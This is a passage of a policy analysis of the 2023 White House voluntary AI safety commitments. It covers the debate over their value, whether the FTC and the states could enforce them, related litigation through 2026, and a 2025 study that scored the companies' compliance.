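The claim about refinement is weaker. The September revision covered more models, which shows that drafters can improve soft law quickly, but it applied only to the eight new companies. Nobody was required to review either version, and changing an existing signatory's promises would have needed its consent. The White House could write the commitments quickly partly because it included only what the companies would accept, but needing their agreement also makes the commitments hard to tighten later.

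Castro and Omaar also described the commitments as a form of "responsible oversight", although the text does not provide for an overseer. They credited "all of the leading U.S. tech companies" with a clear commitment to safe AI when Apple, IBM and Nvidia had not yet signed.

Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, was suspicious of the close cooperation that defenders of the commitments praised. He told NPR that established firms could "game it to benefit them" while newcomers had no say. The July scope clause weakens this complaint about the commitments themselves, because it applied the promises about particular models to companies at the frontier and not to most start-ups. His worry is more serious if lawmakers later copy the promises into a statute that applies to everyone.

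BSA, a trade group for makers of business software, still wanted AI regulation but said it appreciated the effort to "form some of the architecture for regulatory guardrails" (Axios).

### The companies' own reasons

In public, the companies sided with the defenders who saw the commitments as preparation for law. Microsoft said that by moving quickly the White House had created a foundation to keep the promise of AI ahead of its risks. It valued the commitments for promoting "specific practices" such as red-teaming and transparency reports. It called them a "natural complement" to European measures for high-risk uses of AI, whereas Castro and Omaar had hoped for an alternative. Microsoft also suggested that the commitments could contribute to an international code of conduct. Its additional promises included support for a national registry of high-risk AI systems and for a pilot of the National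 AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers access to computing power and data.

OpenAI gave a similar reason. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws for highly capable systems, and that the commitments would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to that discussion. The company also promised to keep investing in research that could inform regulation, including research on ways to assess dangerous capabilities. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection was more restrained and called the announcement a "small but positive first step".

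The companies stood to benefit from this argument whether or not they believed it, because a law based on practices they had already adopted would cost them less than one written from scratch. Lawmakers could still learn which practices worked if the companies published enough detail to judge them. Microsoft's examples, red-teaming and public reports, are among the more specific of the eight promises, but "concrete" overstates how specific the list as a whole is.

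### Nonnecke's article of 31 July

Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, made the most ambitious defence of the commitments. She argued that partisan conflict had blocked so much AI legislation that voluntary commitments "may well be the strongest possible steps". She gave three reasons to value them. The first was that they would help the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers against the companies, and the other two concerned access for outsiders and information sharing.

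Nonnecke pointed out that companies had cut trust and safety staff, reduced funding for research and made it more expensive for researchers to use their models through programming interfaces (APIs). She thought the commitments would reverse some of this damage. The companies promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws and, by her account, to pay for tools and APIs that would let auditors and researchers examine their data and models.

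The July text includes the bounties but does not promise access. The only tools and APIs it mentions are for checking whether a company's system made a particular image, video or sound. Outside experts would take part in red-teaming, but the companies would choose them. A bounty pays a researcher for finding a flaw but gives her no more access than an ordinary customer has. Bounties would not address the new prices and query limits that Nonnecke had complained about, so her second reason is much weaker than it looks.

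Her argument about information sharing is sounder. AI companies compete fiercely and keep secrets, but they face many of the same risks. If one company finds a trick that gets past its chatbot's safeguards, the same trick may well work on its rivals' products. Warning them would do the company little harm, and the company would benefit if they did the same. Companies have less reason to disclose that a new training method gives a model unexpected abilities, because that could reveal the method to a rival.

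Nonnecke cited the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the announcement. Its aims included identifying best practices and enabling independent, standardised evaluations of models. The short interval suggests that the four companies had planned the forum before they signed, so the commitments may have mostly recorded an existing plan. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not part of the launch, but Ee and O’Brien thought they could still share information in a more limited way.

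Six days before her article appeared, Tech Brew reported that Nonnecke did not expect much to come from the commitments. She called it "the elephant in the room" that the United States was still relying on voluntary measures while the EU was about to pass a comprehensive law. The difference between the two pieces is partly that the commitments looked weaker compared with a European statute than with the absence of an American one, although she also acknowledged the European comparison at the start of her article. In both pieces she pointed to the FTC as an effective regulator. Still, "game changer" is much more optimistic than not expecting much, and she did not explain the change.

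### What the court decided in Washington Post v. McManus

Nonnecke also argued that voluntary disclosure could succeed where compulsory disclosure might fail. The First Amendment protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. She wrote that a court had "struck down" a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, and that a law requiring AI companies to open up their data and models could face a similar challenge. Voluntary commitments would avoid this problem.

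The Maryland law, passed in 2018, resembled the Honest Ads Act but had a far lower threshold. It applied to websites that accepted political advertisements and had at least 100,000 monthly visitors. Within 48 hours of a sale, a site had to publish the buyer's name, the people who controlled the buyer and the price. It also had to keep records for state inspectors. A group of newspaper publishers sued, and a district judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing these duties against them.

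In December 2019 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, upheld that order in *Washington Post v. McManus*. Saying the law was "struck down" overstates the result, because the court decided only whether it was likely to be unconstitutional "as applied to these particular plaintiffs" and expressly avoided wider questions about social media. The parts of the law that applied to ad buyers were not in dispute.

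The Fourth Circuit applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure law to have a substantial relation to an important government interest. It accepted that Maryland's aim of stopping foreign interference in elections was important. But the state conceded that Russian operatives had mainly used unpaid posts, which the law did not cover, and it could not identify any foreign-bought political advertisement on a news site. The court was also concerned that the law gave websites a reason to refuse political advertisements, as Google had already done in Maryland.

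Some of these grounds would apply to AI developers much better than others. The table uses the example of a law that makes a developer publish its safety tests.

| Ground in the Maryland case | Would it apply to the AI law? |
|---|---|
| The law interfered with newspapers | No, unless a court treated a developer like a newspaper editor |
| It singled out political speech | No |
| It made websites publish facts about their advertisers | No, since the developer would report on its own product |
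| It compelled speech, and compelled facts count as well as opinions | Yes |
| The state had little evidence that the law would work | It depends on the evidence lawmakers gather |

The case therefore supports Nonnecke's claim that a developer could bring a First Amendment challenge, but it gives little reason to think the developer would win. The Congressional Research Service's *Appeals Court Says First Amendment Limits Regulation of Online Political Advertising* (2020) noted that courts sometimes apply a more lenient standard to disclosures about commercial products. It also suggested that laws with lighter burdens and smaller penalties than Maryland's would be more likely to survive. However, it added that some commentators compare online platforms to newspaper editors, and that courts might examine disclosure laws more strictly if they accepted the comparison.

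### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 provided a closer test. It required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data from 1 January 2026. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled the company's speech, destroyed the value of its trade secrets and was too vague. Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law "modest on its face" in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, but the complaint previewed broader constitutional arguments.

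In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The judge applied an intermediate level of scrutiny. On appeal, xAI wants the strictest level, which few laws survive, and California wants the most lenient. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also told the appeals court that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products deserve a relaxed standard.

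Nonnecke was right that a developer would use the First Amendment against a disclosure law. She also predicted that mandates would "get tied up in lengthy legal proceedings". The proceedings have been long, but California could enforce its law against xAI in the meantime. The case also shows a weakness in her preference for voluntary disclosure. xAI had promised nothing, so without a law the public would have had only what the company chose to publish. The companies that signed had made no promise about training data either.

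A broad ruling for xAI would do more to vindicate her. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, such a ruling could endanger other AI transparency laws in California, Illinois and New York, and even an intermediate standard would give companies a stronger basis for suing than the standard California proposes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026)).

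## The claim that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the promises

Some lawyers thought the critics had overlooked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company signed the commitments, told the public that it would test its models, and then did not, the FTC could arguably treat the broken promise as a deception, even though no law required the company to sign.

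Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission would answer much of the complaint that nobody could penalise a breach. It would also be one of the unnamed levers that Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, had promised to use.

### The law firms' argument

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, a post published by the law firm Kelley Drye on 25 July 2023, made the fullest case that the FTC could enforce the promises. The firm's lawyers included several former FTC officials, among them Jessica Rich, who had directed the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, according to Kelley Drye's *Jessica Rich and Laura Riposo VanDruff, Two Former Senior FTC Officials*. The firm also advises companies on advertising law, so it has a commercial interest in clients taking the FTC seriously.

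The post pointed out that senior people from all seven companies had publicly accepted eight principles at the White House, which put them on its website. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had then written about the commitments on their own sites. The post argued that under the FTC Act, the agency can act when a company breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise is in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech. That includes a promise to follow voluntary principles.

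The firm conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies "wiggle room", and that the companies had agreed only to what they wanted. It claimed only that the FTC could enforce the pledges "for what they are". The agency could not use Section 5 to add a promise about training data, for instance, because the companies had never made one. But the firm considered at least two commitments already specific enough to act on: testing for the listed risks, and publicly reporting what systems can and cannot do.

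The word "already" was premature, because the scope clause limited both promises to future models. Another law firm, DWT, made the same argument more cautiously, writing that companies that broke their promises "could" face action under Section 5. DWT added that the FTC had warned it would watch the public statements of generative AI companies.

### What counts as deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement and restated it in July 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a practice is deceptive if a company makes a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect the consumer's decision about a product or service. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

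A representation can be express or implied. The FTC considers the "net impression" a statement leaves, which Kelley Drye explained as the message an ordinary consumer, rather than a contracts lawyer, would take from it. Accurate small print often does not make up for a misleading headline in an advertisement. The firm said the FTC had used this approach to bring hundreds of cases over privacy policies that were famously hard to read.

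A claim is "material" if it is important enough to influence a consumer's choice. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, although a company can try to show otherwise.

### The precedents

Kelley Drye's best precedents came from data protection. European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weaker privacy rules, but the US-EU Safe Harbor allowed transfers to American companies that certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC treated a false claim of membership as deceptive, both under Safe Harbor and under its replacement, Privacy Shield. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) links to one batch of Safe Harbor cases, in which the FTC approved final orders against 14 companies in June 2014.

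The firm's other examples concerned advertising. Online advertisers have their own codes on matters such as tracking, and the FTC has challenged companies that claimed to follow a code but did not. The post cited a $22.5 million settlement with Google in 2012, over assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser, and a 2023 case against GoodRx, which helps people find cheaper prescriptions. The firm also pointed to children's privacy law, under which the FTC oversees self-regulatory programmes run by industry groups. Those programmes would mean little if the FTC could not pursue a company that joined one and broke its rules.

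These cases confirm Kelley Drye's view that an entirely voluntary pledge can support a charge of deception. But they were easier to prove than a case over the AI commitments would be. The Safe Harbor companies had stated a present fact on their own websites, and the FTC could look up whether a certification had lapsed. The advertising codes were written rules backed by an industry body. The AI companies mostly promised to do things later, to a standard that nobody had written down.

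Kelley Drye also mentioned that the states have "virtually identical authority" under their own unfair and deceptive practices (UDAP) laws. All fifty states could therefore potentially enforce the promises too, independently of the White House and the FTC.

### Nonnecke's version: the commitments as a source of evidence

The argument of Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, also relied on the FTC, but she expected the records of testing and reporting to give the agency "critical evidence" for its oversight. Her argument holds even if the commitments themselves are too vague to enforce.

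If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers after its red-teamers had found that it gives advice on self-harm, the FTC could base its case on the advertisement and use the test results to prove it false. It would not need to show that the company had broken any promise made at the White House. The FTC can also obtain such records before it sues through a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. This is useful because the public reports may omit findings that would be dangerous to publish.

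Her version has a weakness. A company that ignored the commitments altogether would produce no test records, so the FTC would have the least evidence against the worst offender. A company that expected the FTC to read its records might also test less, or have lawyers edit the results.

### Two promises put to the test

The promise to publish a report on each significant new model is one of the firmest of the eight, while the promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks is one of the loosest. The table applies the FTC's test to two failures by a hypothetical July signatory: releasing a model plainly stronger than GPT-4 without any report, and doing very little research on societal risks.

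| Element | Public report on each significant new model | Priority for research on societal risks |
|---|---|---|
| The company made the claim to consumers | Yes, if it repeated the promise on its own website | Yes, on the same condition |
| The claim was false or misleading | Provable, since anyone can see that a report is missing | Very hard to prove unless the company does no such research |
| A reasonable consumer would be misled | Probably, because the promise describes a specific document | Doubtful, because the promise describes no specific act |
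| The claim was material | Arguable, and more likely for business customers | Weak |

The FTC would have a real case on the report, though the company could reply that the release was not "significant" or that the model was not "overall more powerful" than the frontier. Both replies would fail if the company had advertised the model as its most powerful ever and the best in the world. Companies tend to make such claims at launch, so a company's marketing could bring its model into scope.

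The FTC would find it harder to challenge a bad report than a missing one. A company that published a two-page report with one sentence on each listed topic could argue that it had kept its promise, and the FTC would have to persuade a judge that a reasonable consumer expected more. A report published three months late would be similarly hard to challenge, because the commitment sets no deadline.

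The FTC would almost certainly lose a case over the commitment to prioritize research on societal risks. The company could point to a few published papers on bias, and the commitment sets no amount or comparison by which to judge them inadequate. The agency could demand budgets and staffing figures, but these would not show what "prioritize" meant. The nearest thing to a provable breach would be a company closing its whole research group on societal risks while still displaying the pledge on its website, and even then the company might say that other teams had taken over the work.

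### Promises made to a president

The companies made their promises in a White House document, at an event for officials and the press, so they could argue that these were political undertakings rather than statements to customers. Kelley Drye noted that some companies had repeated or explained the commitments on their own websites. The FTC's position would be strongest against those companies and weaker against a signatory that attended the event but said nothing further.

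The White House fact sheet left out the scope clause, so an ordinary reader would have expected testing of every product. The "net impression" principle seems to favour that broad reading. But the FTC would have trouble holding a company to a summary that the White House wrote. OpenAI's own post reproduced the clause, so its readers could see the limit.

Microsoft probably exposed itself more to enforcement, because it wrote its own list of promises and did not limit its testing promise to models above a frontier threshold. The company that promised most in its own words would therefore be the easiest to sue, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

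Breaking a promise also does not automatically make it a false statement. If a company sincerely planned in July 2023 to publish reports and changed its mind in 2025, its statement was true at the time. The companies also said only that they "intend" the commitments to last. The FTC would reply that a promise still on a company's website is a continuing claim about how the company behaves. It has treated privacy policies this way for years. A company could weaken that reply by taking the page down or announcing that it no longer followed the commitments, and nothing in either text would stop it.

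Few people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to publish a safety report, so a company would also dispute that the promise was material to consumers' decisions. A hospital or a bank might well care, and the FTC has brought cases on behalf of small businesses as well as individuals. The testing promise looks more material than the reporting promise, because people want a product to be safe whether or not they would read a report about it. The promise to protect model weights looks least material to ordinary users, although a theft could harm them too. The law serves the public interest poorly here, because the FTC protects people's decisions as consumers, and much of the danger from a stolen model would fall on people who never used it.

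### Settlements and money

Kelley Drye admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. A company that settles accepts an order without a judge deciding whether the FTC's theory was right. The long list of cases therefore supports the theory less strongly than court rulings would, since it shows only what the FTC believed and what companies preferred not to fight. A small firm with a lapsed certification had little reason to litigate, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might do so if accused of breaking a promise to the president.

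The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an FTC rule or an order that already binds it. In Kelley Drye's examples, Google paid $22.5 million because it was already under an order from an earlier privacy case, and GoodRx paid a penalty under a separate rule on breaches of health data. Google and Meta were still under FTC privacy orders in 2023, but those orders probably would not cover a missing safety report.

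It had also become harder for the FTC to get money back for consumers. For decades it had used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask courts for refunds, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that the section does not authorise such payments. Samuel Levine (2023), in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, a speech he gave as director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, called the ruling a "major blow" and said that work against fraud had become much harder. The FTC can still ask a court to stop a deceptive practice, and it can seek refunds by a slower route that starts with its own administrative proceedings. But customers would struggle to show what they had lost through a company's failure to publish a report.

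Levine mentioned one other tool, the notice of penalty offences. The FTC tells companies that it has already found a certain practice deceptive, and it can then seek penalties from any that knowingly engage in it. The FTC had used such notices against false money-making claims. The earlier finding must come from a contested case, not a settlement, so the FTC's habit of settling makes it harder to fine other companies later.

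A first FTC case against a signatory that skipped outside testing would probably bring an investigation, bad publicity and an order lasting many years, with heavy penalties for breaking the order. These consequences offer some deterrence, but the FTC's power to demand documents might matter more than any of them, because it raises the chance that outsiders learn of a breach.

Section 5 is also a poor way to make a company do safety work, though it can make the company describe that work honestly. The FTC's complaint would be that the company had misrepresented its testing, so the most natural order would forbid it to do so again. The company could comply by doing more testing, but it could also comply by claiming less.

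### Levine's warning about self-regulation

Levine gave his speech on 19 September 2023, a week after the second group of companies signed. He did not mention the White House commitments, and he said the views were his own and not necessarily the Commission's. But the last part of the speech was about whether industries can regulate themselves, and his answer bears directly on Kelley Drye's argument.

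He described how the FTC had handled online privacy. In 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law. Less than eighteen months later the agency dropped the request, citing progress in self-regulation, and said it would make sure online services disclosed their privacy policies and kept to them. A decade later it asked for legislation again, which Congress had still not passed.

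Enforcing companies' own promises was therefore the FTC's main approach to privacy for about two decades. Levine thought it had failed. He said its results included routine surveillance of intimate details and an eighteenfold rise between 2017 and 2021 in reported losses from fraud that began on social media, and he called the decisions behind them "grave mistakes". Some of these harms have several causes, and it is hard to say how many a privacy law would have prevented. Still, the record gives reason to doubt that Section 5 would make the AI commitments work. The FTC had brought hundreds of cases over broken privacy promises, but companies could still collect almost anything their policies allowed.

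Levine thought self-regulation could work, and he praised his audience, the National Advertising Division, as a successful example. The division is an industry body that rules on advertising disputes. In his view, self-regulation needs clear policy objectives, an independent body to write and enforce the rules, and above all a legal framework with an outside enforcer. Advertisers also have a reason to report one another, because a rival's false claim takes away their customers.

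He thought AI lacked several of these things. There was no consensus on how companies should report vulnerabilities and limitations, the subject of the sixth commitment. AI companies were "racing in lockstep" to collect more data rather than challenging one another as advertisers do. The commitments also had no independent body. The remaining condition was an outside enforcer, and the FTC could fill that role only for promises definite enough to be broken.

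Levine said that self-regulation of privacy sped up after the FTC asked Congress for a law and collapsed after the agency withdrew the request. If the same holds for AI, this part of his history supports the administration's decision to keep asking for legislation while it collected promises.

### The FTC after the change of administration

In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Under the AI Action Plan that followed in July, the FTC was to review the investigations it had begun under Biden. It was also to seek to change or set aside any order that unduly burdened AI innovation, as DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*.

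The best-known result was the Rytr case. Rytr sells an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, among other things. Under its previous leadership, the FTC had accused the company of giving users the means to write fake reviews and of running an unfair service, and Rytr had agreed to an order to stop offering a review-writing tool. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, because Rytr had not written deceptive material itself and the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, of users who would. Andrew Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, had dissented from the original decision, arguing that a tool does not become illegal because someone might use it for fraud.

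This did not damage Kelley Drye's argument much. The theory in Rytr was that a company should answer for what its users might do, whereas a case over the commitments would be about what the company itself had said. But the decision does show that a later Commission can undo an FTC settlement.

According to DiResta, the FTC kept bringing cases over false claims about AI products. His examples include these:

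- Three companies sold an advertising service that supposedly targeted people by listening to conversations through their smart devices. The FTC said the service did no such thing and consisted of reselling email lists at a large markup. One company agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each.
- Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed to have developed it using a broad range of material. The FTC said the model had been trained or fine-tuned mainly to classify academic writing. The final order bars the company from making unsupported claims.
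- Air AI allegedly misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about their likely earnings and about refunds. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.

The Workado case is the closest to the AI commitments. The company had told customers how it built a model, and the FTC checked whether the claim was true. A company that falsely claimed outside experts had tested its model could face the same kind of case. However, DiResta's examples all concern claims about what a product did or what buyers would earn from it, not pledges to a government.

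### The proposed policy statement of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. It argued that companies market AI as a tool for solving problems, and so explicitly or implicitly claim that their systems give the best answers reasonably achievable. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal is therefore likely to be deceiving its users, though mistakes alone would not count as deception. The law firm Steptoe described this as extending deception law from false statements about products to the design of the models themselves.

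The proposal supports Kelley Drye's argument in two ways. If the FTC can find an implied promise of accuracy in general marketing, it should be able to act more easily on an explicit promise of testing. The FTC also said that companies could change what consumers expect only through clear and conspicuous disclosures, and DiResta notes that the FTC ruled out notices buried in terms of service or fine print. So a company that had advertised its safety testing broadly could not rely with much confidence on a scope clause in a separate document.

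The proposal also fits poorly with the companies' 2023 promise to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. The FTC's main example of improper steering was a model trained to correct what its developer saw as historical injustices. The FTC also suggested that a company might deceive users by changing its outputs to comply with Colorado's law on discriminatory AI. Under the 2026 proposal, a company that adjusted its model's answers based on its bias research could face a charge of deception unless it told users clearly. Steptoe found little guidance in the proposal on which disclosures would be enough. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote in August.

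### The inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covered METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. A senior FTC official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

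On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on a person familiar with the matter, that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and details of privacy policies. The FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify. The demands came amid growing public concern about the risks of frontier models, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

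The requests suit both versions of the 2023 argument. Marketing materials would show what the companies told the public, and documents on incidents and safeguards would show what they did. Evidence from outside testers could settle questions that the red-teaming commitment left open, such as how long testers had and which version of a model they saw. If the companies kept records of the tests they promised in 2023, the FTC may now obtain them, much as Nonnecke predicted.

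However, safety incidents in 2026 drove the demands, and public descriptions of the demands do not mention the 2023 commitments. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI, which Kelley Drye cited as a sign of the agency's interest, became public on 13 July 2023, eight days before the companies signed the commitments, so it cannot have begun as an attempt to enforce them.

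There is no public sign that the FTC has brought a case based on the 2023 commitments. DiResta's list includes only selected recent cases, so it would not prove this alone, but an action against OpenAI, Google or Microsoft for breaking a promise to the president would have been major news. Kelley Drye predicted in its post that the FTC could find ways to enforce the pledges "and probably will", but more than three years later the agency had not done so.

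### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, before the FTC sent its demands on 14 October. On the same day as the FTC's demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They accused it of breaking state consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska also relied on a state law about the design of online services for young people, and that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation.

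California followed in November, when its attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

These suits are the closest thing so far to what Kelley Drye described, and they come from the states, which the firm mentioned only in passing. The eight states are seeking financial penalties without waiting for OpenAI to break an earlier order, which the FTC generally could not do. They also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and several want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models until it can show that they are safe. These requests go well beyond correcting a false statement, and courts may not grant them.

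The news reports describe claims about ChatGPT and the way OpenAI marketed it, and none of them mentions the commitments. That choice of target makes legal sense, because a statement to parents that a chatbot is safe for their children is plainly a material claim to consumers about a product on sale. A prosecutor who has that statement does not need to argue over whether a White House pledge was addressed to the public, or whether the model was more powerful than GPT-4.

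## Whether the companies kept their promises

In 2023, critics expected the companies to go on much as before, while defenders such as Brandie Nonnecke expected more testing and more disclosure. To tell who was right, a researcher would need to know what the signatories did before and after signing, and how similar companies that did not sign behaved. The main reviews from 2024 and 2025 cover only the signatories, and mostly only what those companies made public, so they are better evidence of whether the companies kept their promises than of whether the promises changed what they did.

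### The 2025 scoring study

Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published the most systematic of these reviews in October 2025. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the text. Red-teaming, for example, became three questions: whether the company tested its models with its own staff, whether it used outsiders, and whether the tests covered every danger listed in the commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and all four then settled the disagreements.

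A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports, outside analysis and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Inflection, with 37%, was the only July signatory below 60%.

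The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because their flagship models made no images or sound |
| Public reports | 64% | Every company described what its model could do, but only five published results of adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering a trust and safety team |
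| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had a standing arrangement with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every listed danger |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Bug bounties | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Weight security | 23% (17% in the abstract) | Most companies published nothing specific on how they protected their weights |

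Each indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators count for more in the overall score. Public reports are worth seven points, model weight security three and bug bounties two. A company with good documentation could therefore score well without showing that it protected its weights.

The watermarking score overstates how well the companies did. Of the 59 points the researchers awarded, 32 went to the eight companies whose flagship models produced only text and so had nothing to mark. The other eight still averaged about 84%, so most signatories with something to mark had taken steps to mark it. This is probably the best result for the defenders, because few of the companies marked their output in July 2023, though Microsoft and Adobe had been working on provenance standards for years. The researchers did not test whether anyone could remove the marks, so the study helps to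 answer Andrew Ng's question of whether companies would ship a watermark, but not Christo Wilson's question of whether it would do any good.

The score for bug bounties is too harsh. The commitment let companies choose between a new programme and an existing one, but the researchers made each option a separate indicator, so a company that chose one got only half marks. As the commitment was worded, eight of the 16 companies had kept it, including all seven July signatories and only one later signatory, Adobe.

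### Model weights: eight points out of 48

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% on the weight security commitment, the study's most striking figure, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The commitment has three indicators: a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. Together, the companies earned eight of a possible 48 points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, and Amazon and Google earned one each.

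The 23% in the results section comes from giving Palantir all three points by default. The researchers did this because, to their knowledge, Palantir did not develop frontier models. This raised the total to 11 points, left ten companies at zero, and made Palantir the only company with full marks for protecting its weights. It would make more sense to leave Palantir out, which gives eight points out of 45, or 18%.

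A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. IBM scored zero because it sold security services of this kind to clients but did not clearly disclose that it used them when training its own models, though it may well have done so. Cohere said it limited access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it, but did not mention weights. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but offered no evidence that it had started.

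Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, since details could help a thief. The researchers accepted this, but pointed out that each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had an insider risk programme. Its rivals could presumably disclose the same without making theft any easier.

### Why a low score is not proof of a breach

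Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish reports. A company could have kept the other seven without disclosing what it had done. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but scored zero for red-teaming because it had not described them in enough detail. Apple also scored zero, although it described testing by people inside and outside the company.

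The study's best evidence that companies fell short concerns the sixth commitment. Silence is much closer to a breach there, because the companies promised to publish information. This was meant to include "the results of adversarial testing", but Amazon, Google and Meta each described how they had tested their flagship models without giving the results. Only five of the 16 companies published safety evaluations covering severe dangers such as biological weapons.

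Even here, a company could argue that its model was out of scope. The researchers judged Meta on Llama 3.3 and Amazon on Nova, both released in December 2024, when neither company clearly led the industry. If the benchmark stays at July 2023 levels, both models were probably covered, but if it rises with the industry, perhaps neither was. Google would have had more trouble making this argument, because the researchers judged it on Gemini 1.0, which it had presented as a rival to GPT-4.

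The scoring was also sometimes generous, because the researchers gave a company credit for a good step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Why a high score does not show that the commitments worked

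Companies earned some of the points for things they had done before they signed. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2023, a month before they signed. Those four points were half of the eight awarded on that indicator. Two of Meta's points, for climate research and for education, came from projects it had publicised in 2022. This fits the critics' complaint that the commitments described existing practice.

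Companies earned other points for actions they took after making the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before and after release. The institute did not exist in July 2023, so the agreements were certainly new. But it grew out of the administration's wider AI policy, and the two companies might have made the same agreements without the commitments.

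The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that four July signatories had founded. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned a company up to two points, because the researchers counted the forum as a way to share information with other companies and to share information on risks. Without those points, Amazon and Meta would have scored 60%, still ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, at 53%. The link between membership and high scores is therefore real, but it has several possible explanations. Members are large companies that build general-purpose models, employ safety researchers and publish long technical reports, so they might have scored well even without making the commitments.

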